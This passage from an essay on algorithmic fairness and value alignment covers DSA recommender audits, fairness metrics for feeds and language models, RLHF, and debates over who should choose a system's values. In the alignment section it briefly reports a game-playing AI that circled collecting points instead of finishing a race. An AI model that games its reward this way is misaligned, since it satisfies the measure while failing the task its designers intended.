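European law comes closer to requiring companies to disclose what a system is for. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, which select and rank the posts, videos or products that each user sees. Platforms must set out the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must explain why users see certain information, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers a choice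 of systems, it must let users switch easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

The parameters a platform discloses are different from the objective its system optimises, however. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* gives watch history, time spent and location as examples of parameters, and notes that platforms do not have to list all of them. On a narrow reading of the DSA, a video platform could comply by explaining that watch history matters most because it best predicts what people will watch. It would not have to justify ranking videos by expected watch time.

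Platforms have interpreted even the narrow duty differently. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first audits that the Act requires. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", Snap defined them as the primary factors behind the output, and YouTube and X offered no definition. The Act also requires controls to be "directly and easily accessible", but TikTok redacted its definition of that phrase from the public report.

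*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in more detail. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram checked that users could find and change the settings. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change in settings and concluded that the change had an influence. Chapman considers this the most robust method, but Solarova and colleagues object that the auditors did not report how large the influence was. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to judge whether its settings had worked throughout the period. They were the most open about the limits of their evidence and gave a negative conclusion, while the other three platforms received positive ones.

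These findings come from the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence. But a study cited by Solarova and colleagues gives a more direct reason to doubt platforms' explanations. It used accounts that had never commented on TikTok, yet for 34% of the videos TikTok showed them, it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

The European Commission can demand more information from platforms than users receive. In October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok how their recommender systems are designed and how these systems affect elections, mental health and children. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* notes that the Commission can fine platforms for incomplete or misleading answers.

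### Seeing without the power to change

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned the ideal of transparency behind all these efforts. They argued that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and that the system may change while they are looking. Their main concern was that exposing what an organisation does may do little except make people cynical if nobody can make it respond. They proposed looking across a system as well as inside it, by examining the people and institutions around the software and how they relate to one another.

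Later evidence supports parts of this critique. Solarova and colleagues report that some of TikTok's explanation features had disappeared by the time they wrote. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which an easily understood model did not help people make better decisions.

Disclosure can still be useful despite this critique. ProPublica could not have started the argument over COMPAS without public records of the scores, and the maker of the health-care tool worked on a better prediction target after outsiders showed what was wrong with the old one. But in both cases, the people who used the information were journalists or researchers with time, skill and an audience, which few defendants or patients have.

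Murray-Rust and colleagues ask what would make transparency useful to the people a public system affects. They build on a distinction by the accounting scholar David Heald, who called transparency "nominal" when an organisation releases information that its audience cannot use, and "effective" when the audience can use it. They consider transparency meaningful if it is technically possible to produce, connects to people's lives, and gives them a way to act. One of their examples is Turkopticon, a website where people doing small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk could warn one another about bad clients. Workers could not see a client's record on their own, but the site let them compare experiences and act together.

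This proposal describes what to aim for but offers no evidence that it works in government. Amsterdam's welfare project shows how hard the third condition is to meet. The Participation Council understood the plan well enough to change what the model used, but it could not stop the experiment.

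## Recommender systems and language models

Parity metrics require a decision to compare, a true outcome to check it against and a fixed set of people to divide into groups. Amsterdam's welfare model met all three conditions. It either flagged an application or left it alone, investigators could later find out whether a flag was right, and the city knew who had applied.

Parity metrics are hard to apply to recommender systems. A recommender system may rank hundreds of posts for each user, many times a day. It records which posts a user clicked, but nobody records which ones the user should have seen. The ranking also affects the people who read the posts, the people who wrote them and the people the posts are about. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are even harder to test with these metrics because they can draft an email, explain a disease or screen a job applicant, and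 most of these tasks have no single right answer.

### Equal exposure in a feed

For rankings, researchers usually replace the approval rate with exposure, meaning how many people see each group's work. Suppose 100 users open a feed, and all of them see the first post, 60 see the second, 50 the third and 10 the fourth. If authors from group A wrote the first and fourth posts and authors from group B wrote the second and third, each group receives 110 views.

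Now suppose each group has written two angry posts, which 10% of viewers click, and two calm ones, which 4% click. A platform that maximises clicks will show the four angry posts and get 22 clicks, whereas the four calm posts would get about 9. Both groups get equal exposure either way, so the metric cannot measure whether readers would have preferred the calm posts.

Some definitions of fair exposure require equal exposure only for posts that are equally relevant to the reader. But platforms mostly judge relevance by predicting clicks and similar behaviour, so what counts as fair depends partly on the platform's objective.

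Fairness to the people shown in the results raises a different problem, which is how often each group should appear. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image search for "CEO". If 30% of local chief executives are women, the results could show 30% women, to match the facts, or 50%, to avoid reinforcing the imbalance, and measuring exposure cannot determine which share to choose.

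When someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, exposure matters because the chatbot sends customers to some shops and not others. But when someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can answer from what it learned on other people's websites without sending anyone to them. Comparing the websites' exposure is then irrelevant, because none of them gets any.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

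A feed's objective can matter more to its users than how the feed divides attention between groups. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined this at Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes.

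In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The comparison therefore separates the algorithm's choices from the users' choices of whom to follow, at least in the short run.

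The table shows how the tweets selected by the algorithm differed from the most recent ones. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied among the recent tweets. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
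| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But participants in the study by Milli and colleagues wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. The study did not measure clicks, so this contrast is between how long users in general stayed and what these participants said they wanted. It is also limited to political tweets; across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection.

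The increase in hostility appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. An auditor who only compared the two groups might have found little difference in how they were treated.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the range of views did not narrow in this way. A platform that stops maximising engagement therefore still has to decide how much civility and disagreement its users should see.

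The simulation selected from only about twenty tweets per person, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The effects on readers may also fade. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' dislike of the other side over periods of up to three months.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

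The theorems behind the COMPAS dispute show that a system usually cannot satisfy several parity metrics at once. Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a language model people use for everything cannot satisfy even one nontrivial metric. Their argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

Anthis and colleagues first consider hiding sensitive traits from the model. A bank can delete a column headed "sex", but a language model learns from ordinary text, where such traits appear everywhere. In one of their examples, a sentence explains that a trip to South America was easy for Alice because of a childhood in Portugal. Removing Portugal would remove the explanation. Models can also guess people's age, sex and location from their online writing. The argument that these traits can't be hidden is sound, but losing that option matters little, because fairness researchers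 had already shown that deleting a trait does not prevent discrimination.

The next premise is that parity depends on the population. Suppose a model recommends 80% of job applicants who have a degree and 30% of those who do not. In one city, half of group A and half of group B have a degree, so the model recommends 55% of each group. In another, 80% of group A and 20% of group B have one, so it recommends 70% of A and 40% of B. The model satisfies demographic parity in the first city but not in the second. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on. A company that sells a chatbot worldwide cannot know all of those populations in advance.

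A language model may also have uses with conflicting requirements. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, and sex may also be relevant to someone drafting an email about harassment at work. Engineers cannot simply remove information about sex from the model to make it fair for lending, because other uses need it, and they have no reliable way to remove it for lending alone.

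The last premise is that a system made of fair models can be unfair. Suppose an employer uses two models, each of which approves half of each group, and hires only people whom both approve. If the models approve the same people in group A but choose independently in group B, the employer hires 50% of group A and 25% of group B. This matters because developers often connect models, as when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator. But the employer can test the combined system by comparing the two groups' hiring rates.

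Together, the premises make a good case against any developer's promise that a general-purpose model is fair everywhere, but they do not rule out testing it in a particular use. If a bank uses a language model to accept or refuse loan applicants, it has a decision, an outcome and a list of people, so it can apply the usual metrics. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes applying them by post-processing, even when outsiders have no access to the model's inner workings. Anthis and colleagues also favour testing in specific contexts. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problems.

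### How a user's name changes an answer

One alternative is to look for unfairness in real conversations. Robinson, Gu-Lemberg and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied first-person fairness, their term for fairness towards the person using a chatbot. Older research mostly concerned third parties, such as the applicants whose résumés an employer screens.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a test in which researchers kept a user's request the same and changed the name attached to it. For example, a chatbot asked for career ideas might suggest nursing to Jessica and engineering to William. Because many differences between two answers are harmless or random, the researchers had a second language model judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Using a model for this also protected users' privacy.

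On a random sample of chats, the rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks and older models, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories. The team found no significant difference in answer quality between groups. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a million stereotyped answers in every billion chats.

These figures come from a company's test of its own product and describe models from 2024 and earlier. The judging model's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race than for sex, so the results on race are less reliable. A name is only one clue to who someone is, and a user's dialect or the content of their questions might change the answers more. The test also cannot detect advice that is equally bad for everyone.

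### When groups should be treated differently

A chatbot can also go wrong by ignoring real differences. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of Nazi soldiers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see this as a symptom of a wider problem, which is that researchers and companies often treat every distinction between groups as unfair. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically.

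Their alternative has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four descriptive sets test facts. One question concerns a shop that bans headwear for staff. American law lets the shop refuse a job applicant's baseball cap but generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. The other four sets are normative, so their answers depend on values. One question asks whether society should make a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, white ones, or neither.

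Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model distinguishes between groups when it should not.

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right in the first half and wrongly favours a group on 200 questions in the second half, it scores 60% on difference awareness and 600/800, or 75%, on contextual awareness. Guessing gives about 33% on both.

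The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new ones. More capable models were better at telling when a distinction was appropriate, but no better at difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. Models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when told to be fair. Wang and colleagues suspect that training also plays a part, but the experiment tested only the instructions.

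Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four normative tests with newer models in October 2026. They think models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. To test this, they had models decide whether group membership mattered before answering the question. The table gives the difference-awareness scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

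| Test | Asked directly | Asked to reconsider or remove bias | Asked in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The problem therefore persists in models newer than those of 2024, at least when they must answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues limited the models to a single token (a word or part of one), with no room for reasoning, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

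On some tests, the gains from the two-step method are also less impressive than they look. On affirmative action, the overall accuracy figures imply that when equal treatment was the correct answer, GPT-5.6 Luna chose it about 44% of the time when asked directly, but only 14% when asked in two steps. With two steps, it was more likely to favour a group whether or not the answer key called for it. On harmful assumptions, by contrast, the method improved results on one half of the test and barely affected the other.

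A low score on a normative test can reflect a disagreement about values, whereas misstating the law is a factual error. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for example, would reject the answer key on management analysts. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the tests that match their own values instead of averaging all eight. The models' answers differ widely. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna favoured the underrepresented group in 77% of the questions where the key required it, compared with 29% for Kimi K2.6 and 12% for GLM-5.1, both Chinese models.

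### How developers put values into a model

A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe. Developers therefore train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they proceed as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, chooses the better one.
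3. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each answer a score, called a reward.
4. The developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

The usual formula for the third step turns the difference between two rewards, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a frank answer about a sensitive subject and 40% prefer a cautious one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the frank answer a reward 0.41 higher. A model trained only to maximise reward will always be frank, even though two raters in five preferred caution. If the developer had hired different raters, the model might always be cautious.

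The raters' choice is in effect a target variable, used as a proxy for a good answer much as medical cost was used as a proxy for illness. OpenAI researchers acknowledged in 2022 that this procedure had aligned their model with the preferences of particular people, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

Developers can also write the values down. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and then compares answers by the same principles. Anyone can read a published list and object to an item on it, which is harder to do with thousands of choices by raters. But a principle such as "avoid harm" still leaves the model to work out what counts as harm.

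Either method makes choosing values an explicit step in building the product. A company that tells raters what makes an answer better, or writes rules about how a model should discuss race, can hardly avoid noticing that it is making a moral decision, whereas a bank could set its threshold without thinking of it as one.

### Fair algorithms and value alignment

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Much of this work began with worries about powerful future systems and developed largely apart from research on fairness. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treat the two as related problems. They describe biased court scores and health-care tools as cases of "social value misalignment", in which a technology does not do what society wants or fairness requires.

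The technical failures are also similar. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a program that researchers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Like the health-care tool that predicted cost, it did well on the measure its designers had chosen but was poor at the task they intended.

Designers can give a system values from the top down or from the bottom up. In a top-down approach, they state moral principles and build a system that follows them. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns from people's behaviour or feedback. Written rules are closer to the top-down approach, and preference training is closer to the bottom-up one. Principles can conflict, and designers may pick the wrong ones, but people's preferences can also be hard to defend. In the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a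 self-driving car should save, participants in some countries gave more weight to the lives of people with higher social status.

Much alignment research is about one person giving instructions to one machine. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that this misses the social side of the problem, because a system can do exactly what its user wants and still harm others. The late-fee lender's model is an example, since it is perfectly aligned with the lender. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that AI systems need principles that the people affected can widely endorse. This fits the health-care case, where people agreed that the programme was for the sick, but it is harder to apply to affirmative action, where what society wants is in dispute.

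In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 to see how alignment researchers handle such questions. They found that 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. They argue that this approach borrows the economic view of people as individuals with stable preferences to maximise, and ignores how values differ between cultures and change over time.

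The figures are rough. The researchers searched for papers that cited four well-known works, at least three of which are about learning from human feedback, so their sample was likely to include a high share of papers on preferences. Two people classified each paper, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences, 75% on whether it defined values, and only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

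A paper can also leave values undefined for a good reason. One paper in the sample set aside the question of whose values to follow because it dealt with preventing catastrophic failures, which nearly everyone opposes. That reason does not excuse a company that sells a chatbot as "aligned". According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because of the company's claims about constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated.

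### Which values count as neutral

Governments have begun to set requirements for these values too. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief and sex. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows American federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

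The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. Wang and colleagues also began with Gemini's historical images. On questions of fact, they largely agree with the order that a model should not misstate history or the law to make groups look alike, but they disagree with it about values. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, and includes unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. Many social scientists regard these concepts as subjects for research, and a model that avoided them would not be neutral between those scientists and their critics.

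The question about management analysts also has no neutral answer. Favouring Black candidates takes a side, but so does saying that neither group needs more help. A chatbot with room to explain could set out both views, which the order allows, but a hiring tool that has to rank the candidates could not.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model cards, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can therefore check compliance largely through what a company discloses about its model, and there is no agreed test of neutrality.

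The same month, Trump signed another order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unequal impact on protected groups. The order warned that the law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid such an impact. Whether a corrected result is false depends on what the model is supposed to predict. In the earlier example of unequal sales districts, a correct forecast of sales did not correctly identify who was good at selling.

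## Who should settle the values a system serves

An employer and a rejected applicant can agree on every fact about a hiring tool and still disagree about whether it is fair. The philosopher Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disagreements of this kind never end, even though each side has good arguments. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and what it means to live as a Christian.

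### Is fairness essentially contested?

Gallie imagined a bowling game with no points and no judges, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and a third on spin, and each team's supporters call their own team the champion. They all learned the game from the same admired players, but they disagree about which part of good bowling matters most.

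For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if it meets seven conditions:

1. People use it to express approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
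6. All sides accept the authority of a shared original example.
7. Competition between them plausibly helps to preserve or improve the achievement.

The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, in which people use the same word for two different things.

Fairness in automated decisions clearly meets most of these conditions. ProPublica and Northpointe each understood the other's measure of fairness and rejected it. The sixth is harder to meet because the shared example is not obvious. One candidate is the idea that people who are equal in the respect that matters should get equal treatment. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) concludes that the competing definitions largely share this idea, and that the disputes are about the value judgements needed to apply it. Agreement on such a general idea fits Gallie's account, since his bowlers also agreed on what game they were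 playing.

Better information would settle some disputes about these systems, but not all. Facts can settle whether a hospital's cost records understate Black patients' needs, but not how much risk justifies jail. Better prediction would ease the COMPAS dispute, but people who knew every defendant's future could still disagree about whether it was just to jail one race at a higher rate.

Gallie denied that such disputes are irrational. An argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert, and it can give someone wavering a good reason to change sides. A supporter of calibration has such a reason on learning that a calibrated score can hide redlining. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would take their opponents' criticism more seriously. He also saw a danger that they would give up on persuasion and turn to force. Meanwhile a court or a bank has to decide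 its cases, so somebody has to choose the values it will use.

### The people who choose now

Researchers and engineers often choose a system's values by default. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) objects that any engineer with a dataset can build a notion of fairness into a system without allowing for disagreement. Critics have accused the research field of opposite biases.

Young, Katell and Krafft argued in 2022 that industry funding narrows the range of questions the field studies. If companies pay for work on closing gaps between groups but not for work on whether a product should exist, the literature will fill up with the first kind, even if every paper is honest and no sponsor interferes with the results. The field's record fits this argument. Google and Facebook's research arm helped to fund its 2018 conference, and most of the fairness papers from the early meetings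 dealt with gaps between groups. But researchers had other reasons to prefer that subject, including clean mathematics and an existing legal vocabulary, so the record does not show how much the money mattered.

The opposite charge is that researchers present partisan aims as technical ones. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that the field promotes to regulators a "unipolar conception of fairness" that is narrower than the range of opinion in society. There is some support for this in the field's survey of its own members, in which nobody ticked "conservative". A researcher who calls unequal approval rates "bias" and equal ones "corrected" has taken a position on how far a bank should make up for unequal chances earlier in life, and readers may mistake that position for a finding. The charge is weaker against metrics such as calibration, which many opponents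 of redistribution would accept.

Both charges could be true, because a field could favour left-wing aims in the questions it asks and still avoid the questions most damaging to its sponsors.

### Moral theory

Philosophers have argued about equality for much longer than computer scientists have. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) describes "fairness" in the technical literature as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas and sets out what philosophers disagree about.

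People disagree about what everyone should have equal amounts of, such as income, wellbeing, the practical ability to do things, or political standing. They also disagree about whether the same rule suits every part of life. Most people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote. Binns therefore suggests that equality of opportunity may suit hiring and insurance, while equal rates may suit airport searches, because searching one group more often could damage social solidarity even if base rates differed.

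Philosophy can also reveal faults that comparing groups would miss. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices, but not those that result from bad luck. COMPAS considers crime in a defendant's family, social circle and neighbourhood. Critics usually object that these details correlate with race. A luck egalitarian would also object to using them against a white defendant, because nobody chooses their family.

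However, the theory has trouble with some choices. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson pointed out that it would leave people without compensation if they gave up paid work to care for relatives. Binns similarly notes that someone may stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it. A court's records rarely show why a defendant lives where they do, so even a judge who accepted the theory would struggle to apply it.

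The main objection to leaving the choice to moral theory is that theorists disagree. Suppose a bank can choose between two lending schemes. Under the first, which is more profitable, poor applicants gain an average of 50 and others gain 400. Under the second, poor applicants gain 90 and others gain 250.

- A follower of John Rawls who wanted to do the most for the worst-off would choose the second scheme.
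- A luck egalitarian would first ask why the poor applicants were poor, and might then compare approval rates only among people who had made similar choices.
- A libertarian in the tradition of Robert Nozick would let the bank choose, as long as it used its own money and borrowers freely agreed to the terms.

The Rawlsian changes the bank's objective, the luck egalitarian chooses a metric, and the libertarian sees no need for either. Even Rawlsians could dispute the Rawlsian answer. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) points out that Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of a society, and that nobody has shown when they apply to a single decision-maker. A bank can use moral theory to work out what its position commits it to, but someone still has to choose the theory.

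### Public opinion

Another approach is to ask the public. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause argued in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) that the right metric for a given setting is the one that reflects people's own idea of fairness there, because the decisions affect their lives. They recruited 100 people online for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer.

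Each participant answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The participant had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program chose the next question that would most efficiently distinguish between four metrics. The table shows the share of participants whom the program matched to each metric with more than 80% confidence.

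| Metric | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity (for positive predictions) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected most people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the medical one. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, but politics does not seem to explain the result, since the answers of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives in the crime scenario matched demographic parity.

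The study's design may explain some of the match with demographic parity. It is easier to count how many women an algorithm marks as dangerous than to work out an error rate. When the researchers showed all four gaps to another 20 people per scenario, 17 people's choices still matched demographic parity in the crime scenario, but only 9 did in the cancer scenario. The main comparison also left out equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

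Later studies found different preferences. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) used a credit-scoring model to explain eight metrics to 18 people with no background in AI. None ranked demographic parity first. Seven preferred a version of it that compares only applicants who are alike in relevant ways, such as employment and savings. Most of the others chose counterfactual fairness or the principle of treating similar people similarly. *I think this is fair* (2025) also reports that measures of individual fairness were popular with its participants, although experts seem to use them less.

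Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical knowledge, about a cancer test used on two races. When participants saw that models trained on each race alone were equally accurate, or saw no accuracy figures, they preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races. When the figures were 10 points apart, they gave the highest average rating to a system that kept the gap. They also tended to rate it above a system that raised accuracy for the worse-served race to the level of the other, though the evidence for that preference was weaker. This preference is strange from a patient's point of view, because the lower-rated system would have helped one race without making the test less accurate for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each system against the figures they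 had seen first.

Participants in the three main studies answered different questions, so the results do not directly contradict one another. But they show that an organisation could get the answer it wanted by choosing how to ask. The studies also took the system's purpose as given. A participant could say which crime predictor was more discriminatory, but not that courts should stop jailing people on predictions. Even a clear majority would not settle which values a system should serve, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority.

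### Participation

People can also help to write the rule instead of answering questions about it. In WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, people connected with a food-donation service worked out how it should share donations. The method has three main steps:

1. Participants build computer models of their own views, for example by comparing pairs of possible recipients.
2. The models vote on who should receive a donation.
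3. The votes are combined into a single allocation rule.

Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, credits this approach with involving the people affected and making them more willing to accept the result than if a designer had written the objective. It also doesn't require people to agree on a definition of fairness first. A volunteer who cares about short journeys and a charity that cares about hunger can each build their own model.

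The designer of a voting system has to decide how to count the votes. Suppose five models rank a shelter, a school and a church. Three rank them in that order, and two put the school first, the church second and the shelter last. If only first choices count, the shelter wins by three votes to two. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the school wins with seven points to the shelter's six. The designer must also decide who gets a model, and whether ten volunteers should outvote two charities.

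Discussion does not necessarily resolve disagreement about fairness metrics. Luo and colleagues put their 18 participants into three teams and asked each to agree on a metric. One team voted, another reached deadlock because it insisted on unanimity, and in the third a few members dominated the debate. All three eventually combined a group comparison with a check on individuals, but they disagreed about which should come first. Such a compromise may be good enough for a bank, but it is not evidence that anyone changed their mind about fairness.

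The most serious criticism is that participation can be used to justify a decision already made. The late-fee lender could hold an honest vote among borrowers on how to share out its fees, then call the result the community's choice, although nobody had been able to vote against the fees. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about its fraud model and went ahead with it after they asked the city to stop. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* proposes a stricter standard, under which a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the setting and give affected people a way to assent or dissent. That standard would exclude a consultation in which dissent could change nothing.

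### Institutions and local practice

Hospitals, schools and housing agencies allocated scarce goods long before they used algorithms. The political theorist Jon Elster called the principles they developed "local justice", because each belongs to a particular setting. Das argues that designers should learn from these principles instead of starting with a general formula for welfare.

Suppose a hospital can treat one of three patients, and can measure their wellbeing from 0 to 100.

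| Patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Third | 70 | 90 | 20 |

A hospital choosing among three patients could treat the one in greatest need, the one who would gain most from treatment, or the one likely to have the best final outcome. Das finds all three principles in use. American homelessness services mostly put the most vulnerable first, military doctors treat the wounded whom treatment will help most, and some selective schools admit the pupils likely to finish strongest. Institutions also use queues and lotteries. Each of the three principles calls for a different target variable, so an engineer who asks only for "the best prediction" skips the most important decision, the choice of principle.

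Existing practice can also reflect reasons that a formula leaves out. Transplant services often give organs to the sickest patients, even when operating earlier on healthier patients might produce better results overall. Das explains that favoring healthier patients would make people feel that society could abandon them, which is itself a harm.

However, an institution's habits can be unjust. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis, and it relied heavily on judgements of social worth that favoured people of higher economic status. An algorithm trained to follow the committee would have repeated its prejudices. Das also warns that decisions can each seem just in their own setting and still leave the same group worse off every time.

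*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) starts from that second problem. It draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's thought experiment about a society in which only warriors have wealth and respect. A contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and warriors' children usually win because they are better fed and trained. Even if the society gave every child the same food and training, a child with a talent for writing and none for fighting would still have no route to a good life.

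The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such a contest a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. Jain and colleagues want to loosen severe bottlenecks, even justified ones, by creating more routes to success and more ways of judging people. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. Someone who applies to all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being rejected everywhere if the employers decide independently, but a 50% chance if they all use the same model.

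Pluralism has the advantage that people don't have to agree on what counts as merit. One employer can reward experience and another potential. But it works only where there can be many decision-makers. A defendant cannot choose among courts, and a country may need a single waiting list for organs. Independent decision-makers can also share a bad aim. For example, ten lenders with different models could all be looking for people who will pay late fees.

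### Opposition from outside

Each of these approaches needs the organisation in charge to cooperate. If it will not change its system, people can refuse to use it, but they may lose out on a job or a loan. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) argue that most fairness research relies on companies to fix their own systems, although companies may profit from the harm. They propose giving people "protective optimization technologies" to counter the harm themselves. These tools change a system's inputs so that it does less damage as it optimises for its existing objective.

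Some people already do this. Uber drivers protesting low pay have switched off the app together so that it would register a shortage and raise prices. A browser extension called AdNauseam clicks on every advertisement its user sees, which makes the resulting profile useless to advertisers. Job applicants use software to rewrite their résumés for automated screening.

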